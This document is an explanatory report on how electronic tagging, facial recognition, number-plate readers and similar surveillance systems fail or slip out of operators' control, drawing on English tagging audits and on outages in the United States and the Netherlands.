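# Failure modes and loss of control in automated surveillance and crowd-control systems

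## What the systems do and what losing control of them means

Automated surveillance and crowd-control systems are the electronic tags, cameras, remotely operated locks and databases that police forces, prisons and probation services use to watch people, recognise them and limit where they can go. Some are simple, such as an ankle tag that shows whether its wearer is at home. Others compare every face in a shopping street with a list of wanted people. In England and Wales, the number of people recorded as tagged rose from about 13,400 in January 2021 to 28,700 in March 2026, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. The comparison is rough because the definition changed between those dates. Thirteen police forces had used or were using facial recognition on live camera pictures by November 2025, according to the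 government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

Two kinds of organisation usually stand behind such a system. The *operator* is the agency that runs it and is answerable for it, such as a police force, a prison or a probation service. The *supplier* is the company that provides the equipment, the software or the monitoring under contract. For tagging in England and Wales the operator is HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice. One supplier, Allied Universal, provides the tags and the monitoring system, and another, Serco, fits the tags and watches for breaches. The contracts gave Serco most of the job of making the parts fit together, but the National Audit Office notes that the ministry and HMPPS kept overall accountability for whether they did. (The person at a facial recognition screen, whom the College of Policing calls the "LFR operator",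 works for the operator in this sense.)

### Five steps, and one missed curfew

The systems follow the same sequence of steps. A device senses something, such as a radio signal, a face or the position of a door. Software identifies it by linking it to a person, a vehicle, a place or a type of event. If the result meets a rule, the system sends an *alert*, a message that someone has broken a condition or that the software has found a match. A person decides what the alert means, and then a person or a machine acts. Errors at one step carry into later ones, so an officer who stops the wrong person may have made no mistake except trusting the earlier steps.

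A court in England releases a hypothetical defendant on bail until his trial, on condition that he stays at home from seven in the evening until seven in the morning. His ankle tag sends a radio signal to a unit in his home. The signal lets the unit detect whether he is nearby, but the tag cannot keep him there. At nine o'clock on Monday evening he goes out, and the unit loses the signal.

So far the equipment has detected only that a tag is absent. Attributing a breach to a particular man requires the court's order, which lists his name, address and curfew hours. The system identifies him by looking up this record, and the records are often faulty. HMPPS estimates that one in four tagging orders contains an error. Court staff told the National Audit Office that they type orders by hand, often during live hearings. Many of the errors are missing details that delay the fitting of a tag, but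 an order with the wrong hours could also produce an alert about a man who is where the court told him to be.

The alert goes to a monitoring centre that Serco staffs day and night. The government's *Electronic Monitoring Court Bail Protocol*, last updated in September 2023, treats an absence of 15 minutes or more as a breach, along with damaging the equipment, entering a forbidden area and letting a GPS tag's battery run flat. A telephone call to the house may follow. The Ministry of Justice has published a measure of how promptly these calls were made, *Call to curfew location following possible violation*.

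Serco's staff and the police then make the human decision. Serco's staff review the alert and judge whether to pass it on. Their contract measures breaches over a day that runs from seven in the morning to seven the next morning, and they must first notify officials by ten that morning. The "breach pack", a file of evidence on which an official can act, is due by noon the following day. For the man who went out at nine on Monday evening, the notification is due by ten on Tuesday morning and the pack by noon on Wednesday, 39 hours after he left. The time limit for the pack ranges from 29 to 53 hours, depending on the hour of the breach. By February 2026, Serco took an average of 20 hours from alert to pack. The police, who are responsible for dealing with breaches of court bail, receive the information, assess the risk, decide whether to enforce and update the supplier. There is no national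 target for how quickly they must do this.

If they arrest him, they must bring him before a magistrates' court within 24 hours, and the court can release him again on the same or different conditions or send him to prison to await trial. They may also take no action. The *Electronic Monitoring Court Bail Protocol* warns courts in plain terms that there is "no immediate response" to a breach. Even so, the National Audit Office met officials who had expected the police or probation officers to move at once. That misunderstanding matters for everything that follows, because an empty street outside the defendant's house on Monday night is no sign of failure. The service is working at the speed that the contract allows. (A very small group of high-risk people, known as "specials", gets a quicker response.)

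Other systems fill the same five places differently.

| System | Sensing | Identification | Alert | Human decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Home unit or satellite positioning locates the tag | Software links tag to person and order | Absence, forbidden area, flat battery, damage | Supplier's staff review; police or probation assess | Warning, new conditions, arrest, custody |
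| Live facial recognition | Camera films passers-by | Software compares faces with a watchlist | Similarity score above the threshold | Officer compares the two images | Officer stops the person or lets them pass |
| Number-plate readers | Roadside camera photographs the plate | Software reads it and searches a vehicle list | Plate is on the list | Staff check the image and the reason for listing | Patrol stops the vehicle |
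| Crowd cameras | Cameras film an area | Software estimates density or movement | Crowding passes a set limit | Control room judges the danger | Staff close entrances, open exits, send officers |
| Prison doors | Switches register each door's position | Control computer links signal to door | Door open when it should be shut | Control-room officer chooses a command | Lock opens or closes |
| Custody records | Staff enter court orders and sentences | Database links the entry to a prisoner | Release date falls due | Staff check the file | Prison releases or holds the person |

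*Live facial recognition* compares the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist* of people the police are looking for. *Number-plate readers* (ANPR in Britain, ALPR in the United States) do the same for vehicles, and also store each plate with the time and place it was read. A person can check a plate match more easily than a face match. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) require British police systems to keep a picture of each plate beside the text the software read from it, so anyone can compare the two and spot a misread letter. There is no equally simple way to check whether two photographs of similar faces show the same person. Even a correctly read plate does not show who is driving or whether the watchlist is up to date, so the College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) tells officers that a match should not replace other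 enquiries or their own discretion.

The time available for a human decision also varies. A breach pack can wait a day without any change to what it records. When a face matches the watchlist, someone has to decide whether to act before the person walks away. A prison door's lock may move a second after the officer's decision, with nobody checking for a mistake in between.

### What an alert is worth

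A *false alert* is an alert for something that did not happen, or for the wrong person. The number of false alerts from a facial recognition system depends partly on its *threshold*, the score above which the software reports that two faces match. The police set this threshold. A lower one catches more people on the watchlist but also flags more people who merely resemble them. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) warns forces and vendors that focusing too much on catching everyone on the watchlist could produce too many false alerts to manage.

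The same guidance advises that there should be no more than one false alert for every thousand people who pass the camera. To judge how likely a particular alert is to be right, an officer needs the system's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the people observed who are of the kind sought. On a street where nobody from the watchlist walks by, every alert is false, however good the software. If the same camera, with the same settings, is used where wanted people often pass, most of its alerts may be correct.

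A system can meet its official accuracy target and still send officers mostly to the wrong people. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, the list of terms that British forces share for this technology, defines alerts, thresholds and false alert rates but has no entry for precision or base rate. Officers are supposed to catch these errors by comparing the images and deciding for themselves, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, weakens this safeguard.

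### Lost, degraded and inverted control

An operator *loses control* of a system when it stops working, or acts without a valid command, and the operator cannot correct it in time. American agencies lost control in 2010 when a tagging supplier's system stopped passing on alerts, and a Miami jail lost control when its cell doors opened together, apparently without an order from staff. How quickly an operator must correct a failure depends on the harm a delay can do. Ten minutes without curfew alerts makes little difference to a service that reports breaches the next day, but someone could be killed if cell doors stay open that long.

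Control is *degraded* when the system keeps running but its output is too wrong, too late or too plentiful to act on. English tagging comes close to this, according to figures in the National Audit Office report. A review for the Ministry of Justice put the number of alerts at between 530,000 and 3 million a year, with software errors causing 3% to 10% of them. Staff must look at every alert. Officials record an outcome for only about a quarter of the cases that reach them, and nearly half of those outcomes are "no further action". An officer may reasonably ignore a real but trivial breach, so that outcome does not prove an alert was false. The wide range in the estimated number of alerts is stronger evidence of degraded control, because an operator that cannot say within a factor of five how many alerts its system produces is poorly placed to judge which of them matter.

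*Inverted* control means that the system works, but for someone who uses it against the operator or the people the operator must protect. Press accounts give an example, in which outsiders followed Iranian officials through Tehran's own street cameras. Inverted control is the hardest of these conditions to notice. Control-room staff will notice a dead screen and complain about a flood of alerts, but they see no change when a camera also sends its pictures to an outsider.

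An operator can move from one kind of loss of control to another. Suppose a network fault cuts a monitoring centre off from its records, which are all on one server. That server is a *single point of failure*, a component whose breakdown stops the whole service. People still have to know who is on curfew, so managers improvise. Staff share an account, or an engineer opens outside access that the security rules would normally forbid. When the service returns, nobody remembers to close the temporary access, and months later an outsider finds it. A sensible attempt to keep the service going has turned lost control into inverted control. The sequence can also run backwards, when an operator discovers an intruder and has to switch off the system to remove him.

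Preparing a *manual fallback*, meaning the staff, keys, records and practice needed to do the job without the system, can break that chain. The *Electronic Monitoring Court Bail Protocol* prescribes a modest one for tagging orders in English courts. If the court computers fail, staff complete a set form and send it to the supplier by secure email. This brings back the errors of typing by hand, but staff don't have to work out how to send the order during the outage.

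A milder chain of the same sort happened in England in 2025. Serco moved late to its new systems. Allied told the National Audit Office that it therefore had to take staff away from routine work, which partly explained why its own system became less stable late in the year. A significant network outage that September disrupted the fitting of tags. Allied's account deserves some caution because it attributes part of the problem to another supplier, but Serco's delay plausibly contributed to Allied's difficulties.

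### Accident, overload, attack and misuse

The condition of a system is separate from the cause of that condition. An *accident* is a fault or error that nobody intended, such as a software bug, a broken cable or a mistyped address. In an *overload*, every part works as designed, but more comes in than the machines or the staff can handle. In an *attack*, someone with no right to use the system breaks it, deceives it or takes it over. In *misuse*, someone who has that right uses the system for a purpose of their own, such as an officer who searches the plate records for a former partner's car.

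Any of these causes can produce more than one of the conditions above. An attacker may want to shut a system down, overwhelm its staff with false alerts or secretly watch through it. An accident can stop a camera network or expose its images to anyone who finds them. Operators therefore cannot identify the cause from the condition, and the remedies have little in common. More staff will help with overload but will not stop a spy, and strong defences against outsiders do not prevent misuse by people with valid logins.

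The scope for misuse grows with the number of people who have access. Only approved organisations may connect to Britain's national store of number-plate records, and they may use it only for law enforcement, national security and some public-safety work, such as finding missing people. In 2026 the *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* added the Financial Conduct Authority, HM Prison and Probation Service, the Home Office's Border Security Command and the Insolvency Service to the list of approved organisations. All four may have good reason to be on it, but they add staff whose searches somebody has to audit.

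### Harm to the person watched

A system can hurt the person it monitors while its operator remains in full control. An electronic tag, for example, can do harm even when it reports correctly and the operator receives every message. *Does electronic monitoring (tagging) work for women?* (2026), by the charity Women in Prison, includes accounts from tagged women. One had needed a doctor because the tag rubbed her skin so badly. Another described relatives who grew anxious as five o'clock approached, in case the telephone rang or the police came: "Being on tag affects your family as though they are prisoners as well." These accounts cannot show how common such experiences are.

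A tag can also stop reporting. Its wearer may not notice or may be glad, and any danger falls on other people, such as a former partner whom the court meant to protect. In March 2026 HMPPS was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active order but no tag, 24% of all cases in which someone should have been wearing one. Some were old orders that staff had failed to close, and HMPPS could not tell how many involved people whom nobody was monitoring. It told the National Audit Office that its reviews of serious further offences had found no increase linked to tagging failures. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the National Audit Office also found that HMPPS could not reliably establish whether unmonitored people went on to reoffend.

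The two questions need separate answers, but one fault often bears on both. A location tag needs at least an hour's charging every day, and a flat battery counts as a potential breach that can return the wearer to court or prison, according to the government's guide *Electronic tags*. If a defective battery goes flat, the operator loses track of the wearer just as the wearer comes under suspicion. A false alert takes up an official's time and may also send an officer to the home of someone who did nothing wrong. Wearers can be harmed even if no fault occurs. Nacro (2025), a charity that works with people who have been through the justice system, told a House of Lords committee that some tagged people live in constant fear of technical failures outside their control, and that this fear keeps them from steps that would help their rehabilitation.

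## How agencies come to depend on the systems, and what outages show

An agency depends on a system when it could no longer do the job without it, or could do so only by making sacrifices it would not accept. Agencies rarely choose to become dependent. They buy equipment to help their staff, and over the years the staff move to other work, their skills fade, the supplier becomes hard to replace and legal rules come to rely on the equipment. Nobody can see how dependent the agency has become until an outage, when it has to manage for a few hours with whatever it still has.

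### Fewer officers and fewer cells

The most obvious reason to rely on tags is cost. HMPPS estimates that monitoring one tagged person costs an average of £4,900 a year, according to the National Audit Office. For the United States, the Niskanen Center, a think tank that favours wider use of tagging, puts the equipment at about $1,800 per person per year and a place in prison or jail at about $30,000. The equipment figure leaves out the work of handling alerts, for which agencies that use a contractor typically pay another $10 to $15 a day. That brings the total to roughly $5,500 to $7,300 a year, which is still less than a quarter of the cost of a place in prison or jail.

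Savings of this kind are hard to reverse. Once a prison has released someone on an electronic tag, it gives the cell to somebody else. The British government expanded tagging partly because its prisons were running out of room, so if the tags failed for a month, the people wearing them could not all return to prison.

Staff numbers follow the same pattern. Serco planned from the start of its English contract to cut costs by almost halving its field workforce, partly by sending one officer instead of two on more of its visits. Delays in moving to new systems held up the cuts. By June 2026 the Ministry of Justice had agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the life of the contract. That sum includes up to £6 million to cover surges in demand by keeping on spare staff whom Serco had planned to do without. As of May 2026 Serco still planned to reduce its workforce before September, when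 demand was due to rise.

The Niskanen Center concedes that tagging can add to officers' workloads, especially when they have to respond to alerts immediately. An agency can therefore come to depend on tags without freeing any staff to take over when the tags fail.

### Skills that nobody practises

The idea that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Automation takes over their routine work, so they get no practice at it, yet they must resume it when something has already gone wrong, which is the hardest time to do so. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so for some years the plant depends on skills that their successors will never acquire. She concluded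 that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their staff almost never have to take over.

Later evidence supports her, though more clearly for mental skills than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a simulator without automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found something similar in medicine, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel, doctors working without it found at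 least one growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the software was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could account for part of the drop.

Neither study involved police or probation officers, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork. Officers will not forget how to call at a man's home, but they may well lose the knowledge of where he is likely to be when he is out, which they gain by meeting him and remembering what he says about his brother's flat or his shifts at work. Between 2023 and 2025, 31% of the probation service's target appointments with offenders did not take place, because workloads were unmanageable. Because of these missed meetings, which tagging did not cause, many officers in an outage would have to look for people they hardly know.

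### The price of changing supplier

About a dozen firms sell tagging equipment in the United States, and the Niskanen Center describes their products as only mildly different from one another. An operator can therefore find another supplier, but switching is difficult. It requires replacing the tag on each ankle and moving every order, address and curfew to the new supplier's database, while keeping both sets of equipment running.

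Under its old tagging contracts in England and Wales, with Capita and other companies, HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) lacked access to its suppliers' data, which limited its ability to improve the service. New contracts were supposed to fix that. Serco took over from Capita in May 2024 and inherited 1,200 overdue visits to fit, check or remove tags. By October the backlog had grown to 7,000, partly because the government was releasing prisoners early to ease pressure on prisons. Serco then prioritised the backlog over the move to new systems, so the old and new ones ran in parallel for longer. HMPPS stopped publishing its tagging statistics for about a year because the parallel systems produced inconsistent figures. The changeover finished in October 2025, 11 months late, and the wider expansion programme overspent its £858 million budget by £42 million. The National Audit Office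 attributes the overspend to extending the old contracts and to reimbursing Serco's costs, plus a margin, for longer than planned.

A bad changeover also weakens the operator's bargaining position with the new supplier. The contracts allow HMPPS to impose financial penalties and, as a last resort, to terminate. Between August 2024 and July 2025, Serco was often far below target on three of the four measures that then applied to it. But ending the contract would have meant starting a second migration before the first was finished. HMPPS instead charged the maximum penalties and agreed an improvement plan. This seems to have worked, since Serco met all its contractual targets in March 2026.

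HMPPS has also tried to make it easier to change suppliers next time. Since December 2025 the suppliers have sent live data to a store that HMPPS owns, and it is building its own tool for comparing tag locations with crime scenes, a service it currently buys from Airbus. These measures reduce the lock-in that comes from a supplier holding the only usable records, but they don't address the difficulty of replacing tags already fitted to people's ankles. The contracts with Serco and Allied run until April 2030, with an option to extend them to 2032, and the National Audit Office warns that day-to-day problems may distract HMPPS from planning for what follows them.

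### A law that presumes the tag

Until recently, English courts and prisons could treat electronic tags as an extra. The Sentencing Act 2026, which Parliament passed in January to relieve pressure on prisons, goes a long way towards making them a standard condition for offenders and defendants outside prison. Since March, courts have had to presume that they will suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less. The longest sentence they can suspend has risen from two years to three, and they can attach a tag to a suspended sentence. The Act also lets courts tag people on bail who would not otherwise have been held in custody before trial.

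The largest change affects people leaving prison and was scheduled by the government to begin in September 2026. Many prisoners will leave after a third of their sentence and wear a tag until 40% of it has passed. Someone serving three years would go home after 12 months and wear the tag for a little over ten weeks. People convicted of more serious sexual and violent offences will leave at the halfway point and wear the tag until 67% of the sentence has passed, so someone serving six years would wear it for a year.

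In September 2025, before it had settled these details, the Ministry of Justice estimated that up to 22,000 more people would need tags each year from 2027. These would include about 13,000 prison leavers, 8,000 people on court bail and 1,000 on community orders. The number wearing a tag on any given day will rise by much less. If each of the 13,000 prison leavers wore one for ten weeks, they would add about 2,500 to the daily total. But the work of fitting and removing tags, and much of the paperwork, depends on the yearly figure. The ministry's early work on new projections in 2026 pointed to broadly similar increases, with considerable uncertainty.

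Officials used to have to justify tagging a prison leaver, but under a presumption in favour of tagging they must justify leaving the tag off. The National Audit Office lists exemptions for people who would wear the tag for fewer than 30 days and people for whom it is unsuitable, such as those with no home. These exemptions depend on the person's circumstances, and none covers periods when the tagging service itself cannot cope.

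The services that would have to fill such a gap are already short of staff. The probation service lacked about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026. HMPPS expected to be 1,500 short in September, when the early releases were due to start, and about 600 short by January 2027. The Ministry of Justice expects the police to deal with about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody. Police chiefs estimate the yearly cost of the changes to tagging at around £20 million, and forces say they have received no extra money to cover it.

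Independent reviewers had warned HMPPS not to expand tagging until it had sorted out its orders and its handling of breaches. It went ahead anyway, and by its own measures the service has been running outside its risk limits in several areas. A planned safeguard, the national scheme to fit tags before prisoners leave prison, has already been delayed from September 2026 to January 2027. But in spring 2026 HMPPS planned to release about 2,300 people who had been sent back to prison for breaking their licence conditions, and the figures for April and May show no significant rise in overdue tagging visits. This is a useful test, though 2,300 people is a small number compared with 22,000 a year.

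### What tags do that officers could not

The government still has a serious case for relying on tags, beginning with the number of people involved. Suppose HMPPS lost its whole tagging service and wanted an officer to visit 28,000 tagged people once, at 45 minutes each including travel. The visits would take 21,000 hours, or 2,625 eight-hour shifts. To finish in a day, the probation service would need 2,625 officers, which is more than the 2,200 it was short of in March. Staff in the 183 specialist tagging posts that HMPPS funds in probation would need more than 14 working days each. The officers would learn only who was at home when they visited, and a man with a 12-hour curfew could go out as soon as the officer left.

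The Niskanen Center similarly argues that most American probation departments could not practically enforce curfews by visiting homes. With electronic tags, a court can impose curfews on thousands of people and have some chance of learning who breaks them.

There is also evidence that people commit fewer crimes while tagged. The National Audit Office summarises three evaluations that the Ministry of Justice published in 2025. Among people with curfew tags, reoffending was about eight percentage points lower for those on suspended sentences and about 11 points lower for those on community orders. Among people with GPS tags, it was about seven points lower for some crimes, such as theft and robbery. Under the scheme that compares thieves' and burglars' movements with crime scenes, location data also prevented an estimated 16,000 unnecessary arrests by showing that tagged suspects had been somewhere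 else.

These figures probably overstate the tag's effect. They compare tagged people with similar untagged people, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not see. The evaluations of curfew tags could not fully separate the effect of the tag from that of the curfew. When the ministry measured the same groups by court reconvictions instead of police records, the differences were smaller. A separate study of alcohol tags found no statistically significant effect on how often wearers returned to prison. Nobody has yet established whether the benefit lasts after the tag comes off, or which groups benefit most.

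In an outage, a few hundred officers have 28,000 people to check, so managers have to choose whom to check first. HMPPS can go by the seriousness of the original offence, but it has little evidence about whose behaviour depends on the tag.

### Five reliable parts and 44 hours

A tagging service works only when the tag, the mobile network, the supplier's server, the monitoring centre's software and the link to the police or probation office are all working. Engineers call this arrangement a series. If each of the five parts works 99.9% of the time and their faults are unrelated, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). The service is therefore down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year, even though each part is down for just under nine and every supplier has met a 99.9% target.

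The measured figures for English tagging are better than this for the parts that the contracts cover. Allied reported 100% availability in most months between August 2024 and April 2026. In July 2025 it reported 99.87%, or about 58 minutes of downtime. Availability fell below target again in September and October, the months around the network outage, but HMPPS and Allied have not yet confirmed the exact figures. The National Audit Office did not audit any of these numbers.

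Availability measures only whether the machines were on. Serco recorded no unplanned breaks in service between August 2024 and July 2025, but in most of those months it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications to officials within the time the full contract would require.

The yearly total also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Forty-four hours of downtime split into five-minute outages would trouble almost nobody, but a single twelve-hour outage is more disruptive, and American agencies have had outages that long.

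### Twelve hours without alerts

BI Incorporated, a Colorado company, monitored offenders and defendants for about 900 American agencies. At 7.29 a.m. Mountain Time on 5 October 2010, one of its servers stopped sending notifications. It started again at 7.25 p.m., according to a company statement reproduced in *Sex Offender Database Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. If BI had no other fault that year, its service was available 99.86% of the time.

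The outage cut off alerts about some 16,000 people in 49 states, according to Fox News' *data overload block tracking of sex offenders*. It affected GPS tags, home curfew units and alcohol tests. The database had reached its limit of about 2.1 billion records, each of them a single location or breath reading. BI's developers knew about the limit, but the company had not noticed how fast the database was filling up. Its spokesman admitted that "we should have been able to catch this", but BI's database expert told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Wisconsin, that the problem would have been hard to prevent. He blamed a programming error rather than a lack of memory. There is some support for his account of the cause, because a common type of computer counter can go no higher than 2,147,483,647. The software may have run out of numbers while there was still plenty of room on the disks.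 BI raised the limit to more than a trillion records the same day.

The tags kept recording during the outage, and BI began telephoning state agencies within five minutes of identifying the problem. The delayed alerts went out that evening, so the agencies could not act on them sooner. The Niskanen Center writes that 16,000 offenders went "unmonitored", which is true of the day itself, though the tags still kept a record of it.

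Wisconsin followed its emergency plan for tracking outages. About 300 people there were affected, most of them sex offenders. The state's corrections department told those still under supervision to report to their probation agents, who had them taken to local jails, according to CBS News' *GPS Sex Offender Tracking System Fails in Several States*. Police and probation agents detained about 140 people in all, holding them until the tracking was back and staff could review the day's recorded movements. The department was satisfied that the outage had not led anyone to commit a new crime.

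So Wisconsin's staff could still find people and lock them up, and within hours they had done so for nearly half of those affected. Before GPS, the state's probation officers had done most of this kind of supervision, and many of them would still have remembered how it worked in 2010. But the wearers suffered for a supplier's mistake, spending the day in jail because a database was full. The plan also relied on having empty cells and few people to detain, so it would not work in a country that had tagged its prisoners because the cells were full.

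The absence of new crimes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wearers did not know that the alerts had stopped and so had no reason to change their behavior. They might behave differently during an outage reported in the news.

### When the spare fails too

Operators naturally respond to a failed server by buying a second one. If two servers are each available 99.9% of the time and their faults are unrelated, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. The assumption that the faults are unrelated is the weak point, because a shared fault can take down both servers at once.

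On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software for Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and many stayed down until someone could fix them in person. In Alaska the state troopers warned that night that many emergency call centres were not working correctly, and published other numbers. People who saw the notice could still reach officers by telephone, and officers could still drive to an address. A spare computer would not have helped an agency that ran the same security software on it, as agencies generally do because leaving a spare unprotected would be careless. In a prison control room with two identical workstations, a faulty update could likewise disable both.

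On 17 July 2025 the Dutch prosecution service disconnected from the internet because it suspected that hackers had got in through a weakness in its network equipment. An internal memo warned against reconnecting before it was sure that they had gone. *Speed cameras knocked out after cyber attack* (Cluley, 2025), drawing on Dutch press reports, says that staff could email one another but nobody outside. Cases continued, though slowly, with staff sending printed documents by post and defence lawyers bringing their papers in by hand.

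The speed cameras had no such fallback. Some of the fixed, portable and average-speed cameras stopped catching drivers and could not be turned on again while the prosecutors' systems were down. Only the cameras that detect drivers using their phones were unaffected. Nobody had hacked the cameras, and they may have been in working order, but they had come to depend on the prosecutors' office, which most motorists would not associate with them. The cameras were still causing problems more than a month after the disconnection.

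### A cancelled contract in South Carolina

Some outages have no technical cause. Divine Providence GPS, a small company in South Carolina, tracked people on bail with equipment and software from another firm, Nationwide GPS Monitoring. On 8 January 2026, during a contract dispute, Nationwide ended the arrangement and cut off the service. About 144 defendants in three counties, all charged with serious violence, were no longer properly monitored. This account comes from the blog of Ted Law, a South Carolina law firm that was looking for clients, so its factual claims deserve more trust than its warnings about the danger.

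The courts had ordered the monitoring, but they had no contract with the company that could turn it off. A second server or a better tag would not have helped them. According to Ted Law, Divine Providence had also been operating without the approval that state law requires from the South Carolina Law Enforcement Division. If so, the check that should have preceded all 144 orders never took place.

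Officials still had the ordinary powers of a court. The local prosecutor's office alerted prosecutors across the state so that they could identify the defendants and assess the danger, and judges reviewed the bail conditions. The court also jailed the company's owner for contempt. These steps dealt only with where the defendants would be from then on. In Wisconsin, staff had recovered the missing hours of tracking data from the tags. Ted Law mentions no such record in South Carolina, and without one nobody could tell a victim whether the man accused of attacking her had come near her home while the tracking was off.

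## Electronic tags: from the device to the officer who responds

An outage stops a whole tagging service, and everyone involved soon hears about it, but most failures are smaller and happen while every server is running. For example, a court sends the wrong address, a tag stops transmitting, or a probation officer has no time to read a correct report. In England and Wales, courts and prisons pass the work to two suppliers, which then pass it to the police or probation service. The National Audit Office found that no single organisation is accountable for the result, so much depends on who notices a mistake and how soon.

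### The order

Serco receives about 1,300 tasks a day from government agencies, of which about 220 are new tagging orders. At HMPPS's estimated error rate of one in four, about 55 of those orders are faulty, some because they give the wrong address.

HMPPS is introducing an online form, Create an EM Order, that checks some of the entries automatically. So far it has helped only a little. In May 2026 it still had an error rate of around 21%, and HMPPS did not expect to finish introducing it until December. It is much harder for a form to detect that a clerk has typed a defendant's previous address than to reject an empty box.

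Serco's staff find many of these mistakes and often have to correct them. A review for the Ministry of Justice attributed this to weak accountability for creating orders. Serco's corrections let the work continue, but they also give the court or prison that made the mistake little reason to change its practices. Wrong curfew hours are harder for Serco to catch because they look as plausible as the right ones. The wearer may be the first to notice, when someone phones to ask why he is out on an evening the court had allowed.

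### Two visits and no tag

Serco has until midnight on the day after it receives an order to try to fit the tag. If nobody answers the door, it has to try a second time before the deadline. Its contractual target is to make the required attempts in 95% of adult cases, which it met in February 2026. But only 62% of the people it visited that month had a tag on after the standard two attempts.

The two figures are compatible because the target counts visits, whether or not a tag is fitted. A field officer who knocks twice at an empty flat has met the contract's requirement. Serco could not have fitted every tag, because some people are out, some refuse the tag and some never lived at the address on the order. Still, a manager who saw only the 95% figure would have thought the service was working much better than it was. HMPPS began routinely reporting the success rate in May 2026, two years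 after Serco took over.

Serco fitted 45% of adult tags within the standard attempts in 2025 and 62% between January and April 2026, although the National Audit Office cautions that the two periods are not directly comparable. Serco must also tell officials when it fails to fit a tag. It did so on time in 68% of cases in November 2025 and in more than 95% from December onwards. This faster reporting may matter more for safety than the higher fitting rate, because a probation officer who knows that someone has no tag can at least supervise them in other ways.

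HM Inspectorate of Probation looked at the same problem in the cases of 180 people on tags. It found that only 55% of location and curfew tags, and 60% of alcohol tags, had been fitted in good time, according to LBC's *Victims ‘put at risk’ by major delays in fitting electronic tags*. The sample is small, so the percentages could be several points out. Some people waited up to five months, which is serious even if rare and longer than the 120-day maximum for court-ordered alcohol monitoring.

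HMPPS has piloted fitting tags inside six prisons, which avoids home visits that fail because the person is out or the address is wrong. This does not help people on court bail, who make up about a third of those wearing tags and are often released directly from court. The National Audit Office recommends assessing whether to expand pilots that fit tags at court. Both approaches require enough tags in stock, but suppliers recover only about 60% of the equipment when an order ends.

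### What each tag can measure

At the end of March 2026, 16,264 people had location devices, 8,781 had curfew tags and 5,080 had alcohol tags, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026). Some people had more than one. The location figure includes people on immigration bail who carry a device instead of wearing one and periodically confirm their identity on it with a biometric check.

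A curfew tag's radio signal shows only whether the wearer is near the unit in his home. A location tag, which uses the Global Positioning System (GPS), can record the wearer's route, check whether he attends an appointment and detect whether he goes into an area the court has banned him from entering.

GPS works by timing radio signals from several satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of a ten-millionth of a second becomes a distance error of about 30 metres. Outdoors, with a clear view of the sky, a tag can usually calculate its position accurately. Indoors, the roof and walls weaken the signals, and some arrive only after bouncing off other buildings. These reflected signals travel further, so the tag overestimates its distance from the satellite and miscalculates its position. The reflections change as the satellites move, so the tag of someone asleep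 in bed can appear to drift across the street and back.

If the forbidden area begins across the street, GPS drift can produce a false alert. Software can reduce false alerts by waiting for several positions in a row inside it before reporting a breach, but that also delays reports of real breaches. Some tags also use a radio signal, which can help show that the wearer is near his home unit when his GPS position drifts. A person looking at a map may also recognise drift, because the points tend to scatter around one building instead of forming a route.

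Alcohol tags, which measure alcohol in sweat, registered neither drinking nor tampering on 98.3% of the days that people wore them in June 2026, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders*. At that rate, a person who wore a tag for the full 120 days would have an alert on about two days on average, and nearly 90 of the roughly 5,100 wearers would have an alert on a typical day. The percentage does not measure how many of those alerts were correct or how many drinks the tags missed.

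### When a tag goes silent

The readings then have to reach the monitoring centre. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload*, a unit in the wearer's home passes on the signals from a curfew tag. A location tag generally sends its own data over a mobile network. Coverage can be poor in basements and in the countryside, and networks can fail. A tag can store its readings and send them later, as American tags did during the twelve-hour outage of 2010. These delayed readings can still show a court where the wearer went, but they arrive too late for anyone to stop him.

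A flat battery, a lost signal and a removed tag can all look the same at the monitoring centre, because in each case the messages stop. The tag may first report that its battery is low or that someone has damaged the strap, and if that message arrives, staff have a good idea of what happened. Otherwise, they have only the last known position and the time since then. The software detects the loss of contact quickly, but somebody has to reach the wearer to find out the cause.

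Staff who assume that the wearer has cut off the tag will send officers after people whose tags have faulty batteries, while staff who assume a technical fault will give anyone who has run away a head start.

### Counting the unmonitored

Some people who should be wearing a tag have none, and others wear one that has stopped reporting. HMPPS had trouble counting both groups. In March 2026, it was reviewing 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active order but no tag. That figure excluded people whose tags had stopped reporting after Serco fitted them, because official statistics counted those people as tagged.

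HMPPS has since adopted a wider definition of "unmonitored" that covers anyone with an active order whose tag has been disconnected for 14 days or more, as well as anyone who never received a tag. The same person can therefore appear in one count and not in another.

| Situation | In the published caseload | In the 8,900 cases | Unmonitored under the new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag fitted and reporting | Yes | No | No |
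| Tag silent for less than 14 days | Yes | No | No |
| Tag silent for 14 days or more | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active order, no tag fitted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order ended, record left open, no tag | No | Yes | No |

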